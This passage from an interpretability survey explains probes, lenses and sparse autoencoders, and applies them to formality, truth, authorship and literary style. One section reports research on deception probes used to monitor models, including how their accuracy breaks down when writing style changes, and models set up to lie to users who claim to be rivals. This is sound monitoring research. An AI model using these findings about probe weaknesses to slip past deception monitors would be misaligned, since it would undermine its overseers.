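The control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. But if every input gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises carries over to new inputs, and control accuracy on them falls to chance however powerful the probe is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a better-matched control. Its probes distinguished successful from failed states along a model's chain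 of reasoning, and they could have scored well by learning which positions in the chain tend to succeed. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserved that shortcut but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts.

Someone probing for formality could likewise shuffle labels among texts of the same genre. *Excess Separability*, which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, also requires the probe to outperform the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. For style, that classifier would use stylometry. If counts of small words predict the label as well as the activations do, the probe shows little more than that the activations preserve the words.

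### Erasing what a probe reads

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing the information. They fitted a linear probe and removed its direction from every activation. For a direction *w* of length one, this means replacing each activation *h* with h − (h·w)w. They repeated this, fitting each new probe to the activations that remained, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. If the network relies on the property, its performance should drop after the erasure.

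Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any erasure, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly. Deleting any large part of an activation does damage, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions as a control.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
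|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the last row, a probe could tell where phrases begin far better than the 59% achieved by always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses, because erasing it did much more damage than random removal, and accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the erased labels and retrained the output step.

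Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but this result is weaker than it looks. The erasure removed all but 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

Later methods erase concepts more precisely. Mean projection removes only the direction between the groups' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that both passed control tests that the original procedure failed.

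Removing a single direction can also erase too little of a concept. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) probed models that were arguing for correct or incorrect answers, and counted the directions from which deception could still be read as earlier ones were removed. There were 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these directions may represent confidence, topic or wording, each of which could help a probe predict deception. Deleting any one direction would still leave the others intact, so single-direction ablation is not a necessity test (*Refit the Probe*, 2026).

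### Sentiment, truth, place and time

The best-known early result came in 2017, when Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. A linear probe for sentiment then put most of its weight on one of the network's 4,096 units. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. Holding it at a high value while the network generated text produced positive reviews, and holding it at a low value produced negative ones.

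Sentiment appears to have a precise location in this network, but the network was trained only on reviews, where little matters more than whether the customer is pleased. In the general-purpose models that Tigges and colleagues studied, sentiment lies along a direction spread over many coordinates.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and others asked how often a few neurons are enough to detect a feature. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most *k* nonzero weights. With *k* = 1, the probe uses only the best single neuron, and raising *k* shows how quickly accuracy improves with more neurons. They tested over 100 features in seven models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent features through combinations of neurons that also responded to other things. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed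 dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the text being in French.

Language is about the coarsest property of how a text is written, so finding a neuron that responds to French is only weak evidence that there is one for irony. A successful sparse probe shows that a few neurons are enough to read a property, but the model may use other neurons too. A neuron that seems to respond only to that property on one test set may also respond to something else in other text. Researchers can fit the same kind of probe to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons.

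Probes can predict quantities as well as categories. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world but only about 36% for places within New York City. With the same method, they could estimate roughly when historical figures lived and when songs, films and books came out. Accuracy fell when they held out whole regions rather than scattered places, so some of it probably came from recognising which country a place belonged to.

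Truth has proved harder to detect. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small classifier could distinguish true from false statements with 71–83% accuracy, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that such probes failed even on simple negations of their training statements. In the same year, Samuel Marks and Tegmark found directions in Llama models that transferred much better between subjects, such as from number comparisons to Spanish translations. A direction that works for several subjects is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, but it could still track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people assert a claim.

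### Whether probes hold up on new data

Much recent work probes for deception, because developers want to monitor models for it. This work usually reports the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

Some probes detect deception very well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 scored 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception they had not been trained on. Boxo and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the model. Their probes were at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% in models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% in versions of those larger models trained to reason at length.

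A change in writing style can break a deception probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes across Google's Gemma 3 models and found that ordinary training produced fragile probes, which seemed to get worse as model size increased. Adding texts in varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. The information had been readable from the activations all along, but training on a narrow dataset had led the probes to a direction that worked only for some styles. A probe for style could presumably fail in the opposite way, by relying on subject matter.

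*The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates this problem in models that answer truthfully when a user claims to be an ally and falsely when the user claims to be a rival. With allies, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those examples could learn to read either one. Such probes scored near zero on rivals at the final layer, which suggests that they read the model's answer. Probes trained on both kinds of examples scored 1.000 at the same layer. In one variant, two probes scored perfectly on new examples with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same examples with rivals.

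Held-out accuracy can't reveal this problem, because the held-out examples contain the same coincidence. If every ornate passage in a dataset is also old, more passages from that dataset can't show whether a probe detects ornateness or age, but a few ornate modern passages can.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* points out that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the chosen token and layer. The model may represent it along a curve, at another token or in another layer.

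### Readouts in words

A probe can find only what someone has labelled. An alternative is to turn an activation into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into scores for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. This works reasonably well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the scores match the model's eventual prediction.

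In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title borrows from a theory of consciousness, in which a global workspace is a limited store whose contents many processes can read. Their Jacobian lens starts by asking how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final layer's vector at that position or a later one, *t′*. They average these effects over positions and a thousand texts:

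J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Applying J(ℓ) to an activation and then scoring the vocabulary as usual gives the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Because of the averaging, these can be words the model is not about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 prompts. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered more of those steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens, which tended to skip to the answer.

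The same study also tested ordinary probes. The researchers built a probe direction for each hidden step from average activations, then split it into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the lens directions. Most of what a probe finds may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches this kind of answer.

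But probes can read things that the lens misses. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, the score of a tense probe with its lens part removed rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The opposite happened when the researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's list, but the score of the probe for Python code hardly changed.

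The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names, which excludes free indirect style. It gives a list of words without the relations between them. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues released code for open models but ran their main experiments on Anthropic's closed models.

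Other methods produce whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues describe activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation, and natural-language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Sentences can express relations that a word list cannot, but these methods take more compute and may produce false details, since a model trained to rebuild activations can learn to use false descriptions.

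A comparison between the methods shows how hard they are to check. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator either the Jacobian lens or a natural-language autoencoder and scored its conclusions about six transcripts. The two methods scored about equally on four. In another, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had identified the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed no sign of this. The lens was marked wrong, but the reference conclusions had come from work with the autoencoder, so the lens may have missed something or the autoencoder may have produced a false result.

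### Register and tone in words

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a few properties of style, including dialect, register (roughly, formality) and tone. Before showing the model a passage, they asked it either to predict the next word or to name the property. The property's name appeared in the lens at several positions in the passage when the model had to name it, but at few or none when the model only had to predict the next word. The model's predictions still fitted the style. For example, it wrote "colour" after a passage with British spelling. The study gives only one example for each property, so this evidence is only suggestive.

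A test with eight passages in different languages supports it. After a Spanish passage, swapping the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" made the model name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was present in the lens in both cases, but the model evidently didn't need it to write Spanish. If literary style works the same way, finding "ironic" in a readout would show that the model can name the irony, but the representation that keeps its prose ironic could be elsewhere.

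Some kinds of writing seem to depend on what the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. Even at the heaviest setting, the model classified sentiment about as well as before, but its sonnets became much worse. With a milder removal, they asked it to describe someone opening a letter from a person who had been silent for years. The descriptions stayed detailed and coherent but read more like logs of events than accounts of an experience. In short stories, the same removal reduced the language of experience but lowered the stories' grades only slightly. However, language models did the grading, and leaving out a character's feelings changes a story's content as well as its style.

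## Probes applied to authors and literary style

Identifying who wrote a novel is a harder test of whether a probe can detect style than identifying formality or tone. The labels are easy to get because the title page names the author. But a probe can also identify a novelist by the subjects, settings and period that the books share, not just by their style.

### Telling *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway*

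In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into excerpts of a fixed length, which they varied from 4 to 128 tokens. They ignored sentence boundaries, and an excerpt could end in the middle of a word. They ran the excerpts through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and saved the last token's activation after every layer. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they trained a linear probe on 70% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest.

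The probe picked the right novel more than 90% of the time with longer excerpts and later layers, but did much worse with very short excerpts or early layers. The pattern was the same in small models from Google, Alibaba and Hugging Face, and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tested on Melville's *Pierre* and Austen's *Emma*.

Sarfati and colleagues stress that probes can read authorship from deep layers but not from early ones. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the last token's vector contains nothing about the earlier tokens until attention brings it in. The rise in accuracy shows that the model gathers enough information at the last token to identify the novel, but it doesn't show that this information is abstract, because a rough tally of the words in the excerpt would build up in the same way.

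The difference between the two novels also lies in a small part of activation space. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, ranked from largest to smallest. The probe's accuracy levelled off when it could use about the first 16 components, out of 2,048 dimensions. A linear probe for two books needs only one direction, and the first 16 components apparently contain most of it, so this result does not mean that style has 16 dimensions.

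### Books by the same author

Sarfati and colleagues then trained a nonlinear probe to identify which of 13 books by seven authors an excerpt came from. It was correct for 75% of 128-token excerpts, compared with about 8% for random guessing. One of the books is in French and should be easy to identify, so accuracy on the English books was probably a little lower.

Their argument that the probe reads style depends on its mistakes, which were mostly between books by the same author:

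| Author | Books | Confusion with the same author's books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 2 | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 2 | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 3 | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 2 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 2 | 6.6% | 2.1% |

If the probe could detect only the author, it would have to guess between an author's two books and would be wrong about half the time. Its error rate was close to that for Hawthorne and Woolf. But it rarely confused Melville's *Moby Dick* with his *Pierre*, although he published them only a year apart. *Moby Dick* is about whaling and *Pierre* is about a young man's family troubles, so the probe was very likely detecting subject matter or names. The books it confused most are also alike in more than style. Woolf's *Night and Day* and *The Voyage Out* both follow young Englishwomen who become engaged.

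The labels in this experiment are books, and the probe's training and test excerpts come from the same books. Character names recur throughout a novel, and Sarfati and colleagues left them in. Some of their excerpts from *Silas Marner* contain the words "Silas Marner", and others mention his loom. A probe could also learn a good deal about which novel is which from their settings, such as a weaver's village in one and London in the other.

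### Shuffled words and translated novels

To test whether the probes depend on syntax, Sarfati and colleagues split each excerpt into blocks and shuffled them. Probes still distinguished Eliot from Woolf 92% of the time with blocks of 32 tokens, 95% with blocks of four, and 97% when every token was shuffled separately. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the main signal might be lexical rather than syntactic. They were more cautious in the final version, but the result shows that these probes don't need word order.

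Shuffling counts against the explanation that the model recognises memorised sentences, since the shuffled sentences are unlikely to appear in its training data. But the excerpt still contains "Silas" and "loom", so shuffling does not separate style from topic.

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps its subject matter. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French, where it was right 79% of the time. Without further training, it was right 82% of the time on the English translations. On pairs that included Zola's *Germinal*, it was right only 63–65% of the time in either language, so the direction it learned was at least partly specific to Flaubert and Hugo. But the English versions are still about an unhappy marriage in Normandy and a civil war, and the characters largely keep their names. The transfer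 is therefore at least as good evidence for topic as for style, and it rests on a single pair of novels.

This study's strongest evidence for style comes from a control with generated text. Sarfati and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, write novels in a nineteenth-century manner on the same six topics, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear probes on Llama's activations could identify which model had written an excerpt. Both models wrote on every topic, so the broad topic can't explain this result, and the texts were new, so Llama can't have memorised them. However, each model may have invented its own characters and settings, and the probes could have detected these recurring across excerpts instead of style. Training the probes on five topics and testing them on the sixth would have been a stricter test.

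### Single sentences from 27 authors

Testing on a book left out of training is a better way to separate an author from a book. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, did this with 81 English novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. They used single sentences of 20 to 50 words and withheld one of each author's three novels. Their second dataset had 30 novels in five genres, each novel by a different author, and they withheld one novel per genre.

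They fine-tuned the models instead of using an ordinary probe, continuing the training until the models answered a sentence with its author's name or its genre. High accuracy therefore shows what a model can learn to recognise, which may not have been readable from its activations before fine-tuning.

The two best models were Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, an older model from Google. Both identified the author of more than 50% of the sentences and the genre of more than 70%. Accuracy was much lower on novels withheld from the fine-tuning data, at roughly 24% for authors (about 6.5 times chance) and 50% for genres (about 2.5 times chance). Much of what the models had learned was evidently specific to particular novels. Still, 24% accuracy across 27 authors is difficult to explain without some signal that carries over between an author's books.

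Some of that signal may come from content rather than style. Withholding a novel removes most of the recurring names, but not an author's favourite subjects or period, and a few of the novels share characters, as Thackeray's *The Virginians* does with *Henry Esmond*, to which it is a sequel. When Hicke and Mimno masked all proper nouns in the withheld novels, accuracy fell by about 9% for Llama-3 and 4% for Flan-T5, so names account for only a small part of the result.

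### Memorised novels

Famous novels are on many websites, so a model may have been trained on them. To test for this, Hicke and Mimno asked the models, before any fine-tuning, who had written each sentence. In the prompt shown in their preprint, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training, gave two solved examples and required a guess.

Llama-3 identified the right author for 33% of the sentences. It did better with more famous authors, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with the length of an author's Wikipedia page. It was right for 88% of the Dickens sentences but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist few people now read. Flan-T5 XL identified the right author for only one sentence in the test set. Hicke and Mimno conclude that Llama-3 partly relies on memorised text, while Flan-T5 learns the styles during fine-tuning.

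The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. A model could use the name Mrs. Sowerberry to identify a sentence as coming from *Oliver Twist* without having memorized the sentence. Llama-3 may also recognize Dickens's style better than Corelli's because it was trained on more of his writing. Flan-T5's score is so low that it is hard to interpret. Dickens wrote one twenty-seventh of the sentences, so a model that always answered "Charles Dickens" would be right 3.7% of the time, hundreds of times as often as Flan-T5 was. Flan-T5 may have been unable to do the task as prompted.

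Fine-tuning raised Llama-3's accuracy at recognising Corelli's sentences from 1.3% to 62%, but lowered its accuracy on Dickens from 88% to 44%. Before fine-tuning, it had already recognised 133 of the 134 Dickens sentences that it got right afterwards. Its final accuracy on Dickens therefore reflects almost entirely what it had learned before fine-tuning, while its accuracy on Corelli reflects what it learned from the training sentences.

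Sarfati and colleagues used a different check, giving their models passages from the novels to continue. The models could not do so accurately for long, so they had not memorised substantial parts of the novels. But recognising a passage is easier than reciting it, and a probe might pick up this recognition, which would depend on the book's fame as well as its style.

### Which traits the models use

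Hicke and Mimno studied which traits help identify an author or a genre. They altered sentences, examined which words the model attended to, and compared how authors use the same word.

The first method gives the clearest results. Removing capital letters and punctuation slightly reduced accuracy for authors but hardly affected it for genres, which fits the idea that punctuation is a personal habit. Masking stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "she") reduced accuracy much more. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it even more, with a difference of about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5. The models seem to rely at least as much on the rest of the vocabulary, where style is harder to separate from subject, as on the stop words traditionally used in stylometry.

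Shuffling the words also reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy to below that of a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. Sarfati and colleagues' probes did not need word order, but the two experiments test different things. Sarfati and colleagues fitted their probes to shuffled text, which shows that the words alone are enough to distinguish two novels. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on normal sentences and tested them on scrambled ones. A model can come to rely on word order even if word choice would have been enough, and it may also do badly on scrambled sentences just because they are unlike its fine-tuning data. Distinguishing 27 authors by single sentences is also much harder than distinguishing two, and may well require more than vocabulary.

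The second method, applied only to Flan-T5, measured the attention from the tokens of an author's name to each word in the sentence. Punctuation made up 16% of the most distinctive tokens for authors and 12% for genres. Pronouns were the most common kind of stop word. "Her" and "she" were distinctive of female authors, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" of male ones. This may reflect who the characters are as much as how the authors write. Attention is also only a rough guide to influence, because a model can attend to a token without using much of the information in it.

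For the third method, Hicke and Mimno averaged Flan-T5's activations for each word across all of an author's sentences. This gives one vector for Hardy's use of "light", for example, and another for Woolf's. The more an author's vectors differed from the average of all authors, the better the fine-tuned model recognised that author (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.57). Genres showed no such relationship. However, the measure treats a word that an author never uses as having no similarity to the average, so it mixes how authors use words with which words they use.

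### Holding the topic fixed

A study can avoid confusing style with topic by varying one while keeping the other the same. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* that scholars who study disputed documents may need to check that a program relies on style rather than topic.

In authorship verification, a model decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Texts by one person often share a topic, so the model can do well by comparing topics. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) controlled for this by changing the training pairs, using labels for the conversation or domain each text came from. Two people in the same conversation are probably discussing the same thing. If the training pairs contrast their texts, a shared topic no longer suggests a shared author, and the model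 has to use something else to identify the writer. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) reports that controlling for conversation produced representations of style that were more independent of content.

Novelists don't take part in a common conversation, but some writers have told one story in many styles. Icard and colleagues used Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retells a minor quarrel on a bus in 99 ways, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes*, a collection of very short news items on many subjects in a single ironic style. They took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o rewrite them to fill in the missing combinations:

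| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau's story, rewritten in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's items, rewritten in Queneau's styles |

They then ran the texts, in French and in English, through 12 embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They compressed the vectors to two dimensions and measured each group's spread, the average distance between a text's vector and the group's centre.

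Varying the topic increased the spread in nearly every model. Varying the style of texts on many topics did so in all 12 models and both languages. Results were less consistent for the bus story, where the topic is constant. In English, six of the models placed Queneau's many styles significantly closer together than the versions rewritten in one style. This may be partly because the English rewriting prompt also cut the texts to under 30 words. Overall, topic had a larger effect than style in nine models for French and 11 for English. However, many embedding models are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so this is little evidence of which matters more inside a model that writes text.

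Among the texts about the bus, differences in spread correlated modestly with the rates of function words and punctuation and with measures of complexity and vocabulary. The correlations were at most 0.36 in French and 0.25 in English. When the topic is fixed, the remaining differences are thus mostly in features that stylometry counts.

A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), tested individual authors in a similar way. Three language models rewrote 96 texts by Stéphane Tufféry, all about the same bus journey in Paris, in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier based on short sequences of letters correctly attributed 97% of held-out originals by these authors. It attributed 66% of the imitations to the intended author, compared with 33% expected from guessing, so the rewriting transferred only part of each style.

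The study tested 13 embedding models and reported "moderate-to-weak" sensitivity to style. The traits it highlights, such as word and sentence length, letter patterns and vocabulary, mostly had correlations with spread of between 0.1 and 0.2, which corresponds to 1–4% of the variance. The rate of named people and places had among the strongest correlations, including in the rewritten texts. When a model imitates Proust by adding names to a bus journey, it also changes what the passage is about, though literary scholars may well count his many allusions as part of his style.

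### Perspective and structure

Probes can detect style in activations, though most of the evidence is about word choice. The words alone are enough to distinguish two novels, and the traits that remain detectable after controlling for topic are mostly ones a program can count. Earlier work by Lyu and others, cited by Sarfati and colleagues, found directions for formality and vocabulary complexity, which also depend mainly on word choice.

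The evidence on perspective is much weaker. Pronouns can separate first-person from third-person narrators, and they helped Hicke and Mimno's models, but they do not show whose thoughts a third-person sentence expresses. Sarfati and colleagues come closer to addressing perspective with a map of each book's average activations. Woolf's and Joyce's novels are near each other on the map, while Austen's novels and the American novels each form a separate group. Sarfati and colleagues relate this to narrative technique, noting that Woolf and Joyce pioneered stream of consciousness and that Austen used free indirect style within a more traditional realism. But the Woolf novels on the map are her first two, which are fairly conventional. The groups also match the dates of the books, which are 1811–1815 for Austen, 1850–1883 for the Americans, and 1915–1922 for Woolf and Joyce, so changes in English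 vocabulary over a century could produce the same map.

Most of the texts are too short for studying narrative structure. Hicke and Mimno used single sentences, and Sarfati and colleagues' longest excerpts have 128 tokens, about the length of the second clock scene. A writer can delay a fact within a passage of that length, but the passage is too short to show how a novelist paces a chapter. Queneau's book includes a version that tells the events backwards, but Icard and colleagues measured the spread of all 73 styles together, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

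A test for perspective would need passages that differ in whose thoughts they express but share their topic and nearly all their words. For example, a probe for free indirect style should respond to "One did leave keys on sills" when it is the character Owen's excuse, but not when it is the narrator's remark.

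## Feature dictionaries: splitting activations into named parts

An algorithm builds a feature dictionary by splitting a model's activations into thousands or millions of directions. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. Unlike a probe for free indirect style, this method doesn't need passages that someone has already labelled, so in principle it could reveal a trait of style that no critic has named.

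### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations from one layer of a language model. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into one number for each feature,

z(i) = max(0, e(i)·h + b(i)),

where e(i) is the direction that the encoder reads and b(i) is a constant, usually negative, so that weak matches come out as zero. The resulting list *z* is called the sparse code because most of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

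ĥ = c + z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + … + z(n)d(n).

Each d(i) is a direction of length one, *c* is a constant vector, and *n* is much larger than the number of dimensions. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 3,584 numbers per token, has public dictionaries with 16,000 to a million features.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z(1) + … + z(n)).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Without the second term, infinitely many codes could rebuild the same activation. Any method without labels needs a further assumption to choose among them, and here that assumption is sparsity. But the penalty also makes every entry of the code a little too small. Many newer dictionaries avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest entries (*k* is often between 32 and 64) and sets the rest to zero.

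In a small example, activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for legal vocabulary, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for irony. The encoder uses the same three directions, with k = 1 and no constants. The activation (1.2, 1.6) has dot products of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 with them. The encoder keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) would also reconstruct it exactly, but with two features instead of one.

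Now suppose a lawyer asks a sincere question. Legal vocabulary and a question add up to (1, 1), whose dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4. The encoder keeps only the 1.4 and the decoder returns (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. The code indicates irony where there was none. The λ version can go wrong in the same way. With λ = 0.1, the correct code has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while the wrong one has a loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.18. A real dictionary has far more dimensions and its directions overlap less, but training still favors codes with few features, whether or not they are the right ones.

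### How a feature gets its label

The features in a newly trained dictionary have numbers but no names. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used a typical labelling procedure on a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and, for each of 36,864 features, collected the 16 contexts in which it was most active. They then gave a larger language model each feature's contexts, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe what the feature captures. The descriptions include keyboard shortcuts, the ends of sentences, and dashes.

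Researchers usually score such labels by giving another language model the label and some new passages, and asking it to predict where the feature is active. The label of a useful feature can still be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that distinguished Italian places from others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

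Labels of this kind describe when a feature is active, not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares a feature's decoder direction with the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token, to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "frozen", "freezer" and "coldest". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the share depends on the choice of threshold.

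Liu and Deng also tested whether these features affect the output. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they removed a feature and measured the change in the score of the token it most promotes. In 88–100% of comparisons, the change was larger than after removing a similarly sized feature with no coherent group of tokens. The labels are therefore informative about the model's behaviour, but they describe vocabulary. If a model had a feature for sentence rhythm, it would probably be among the other three-quarters of features, which are much harder to name.

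### The landmark dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first widely noticed dictionary for a language model in October 2023. Their main dictionary split the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model into about 4,000 features. Some features were each active almost only on one kind of text, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. In a blind comparison, a rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

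In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on one middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The most famous feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. They also reported much more abstract features, for bugs in code, flattery, secrecy, inner conflict and deception.

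The evidence for the code feature was unusually good. The feature was active on many kinds of mistakes in several programming languages, but not on ordinary spelling mistakes in English. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is some evidence that the model uses the feature, because changing it affected the model's predictions about what the program would do and not just its choice of words.

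The evidence for the deception and flattery features consisted mostly of examples of text that activated them and a few demonstrations of steering. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. The same distinction applies to knowing about irony and writing ironically.

The largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet was also far from complete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the dictionary's training data were less likely to have a feature. A general-purpose dictionary may therefore lack a feature for a little-read novelist, even if the model can imitate that novelist.

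### Features that split, merge and disappear

Bricken and colleagues found that features tend to split as a dictionary gets larger. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, while a larger one had three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. If a dictionary revealed the model's own units, a larger one would add new features and leave the old ones alone. Bricken and colleagues saw the splitting as extra detail, but it means that the number of features a concept has depends partly on the size of the dictionary. One dictionary may have a single feature for irony and another may have twelve, even if both were trained on the same model.

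Feature absorption is harder to defend. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a feature for words that begin with "e". The word "elephant" should activate both this feature and one for elephants. But the code is sparser if the elephant feature's direction also includes the part for beginning with "e", because then one feature is enough. The supposedly general feature then activates on words that begin with "e", except "elephant". Likewise, a general feature for irony might be inactive on Austen if the dictionary had a separate Austen feature, so a researcher who looked only at the irony feature would conclude that the model had missed the irony in *Emma*.

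The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the features were shared between dictionaries with different starting points. Most of the features therefore reflect, at best, one of many ways to divide up the activations. The same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues divided individual features further by training a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. They split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

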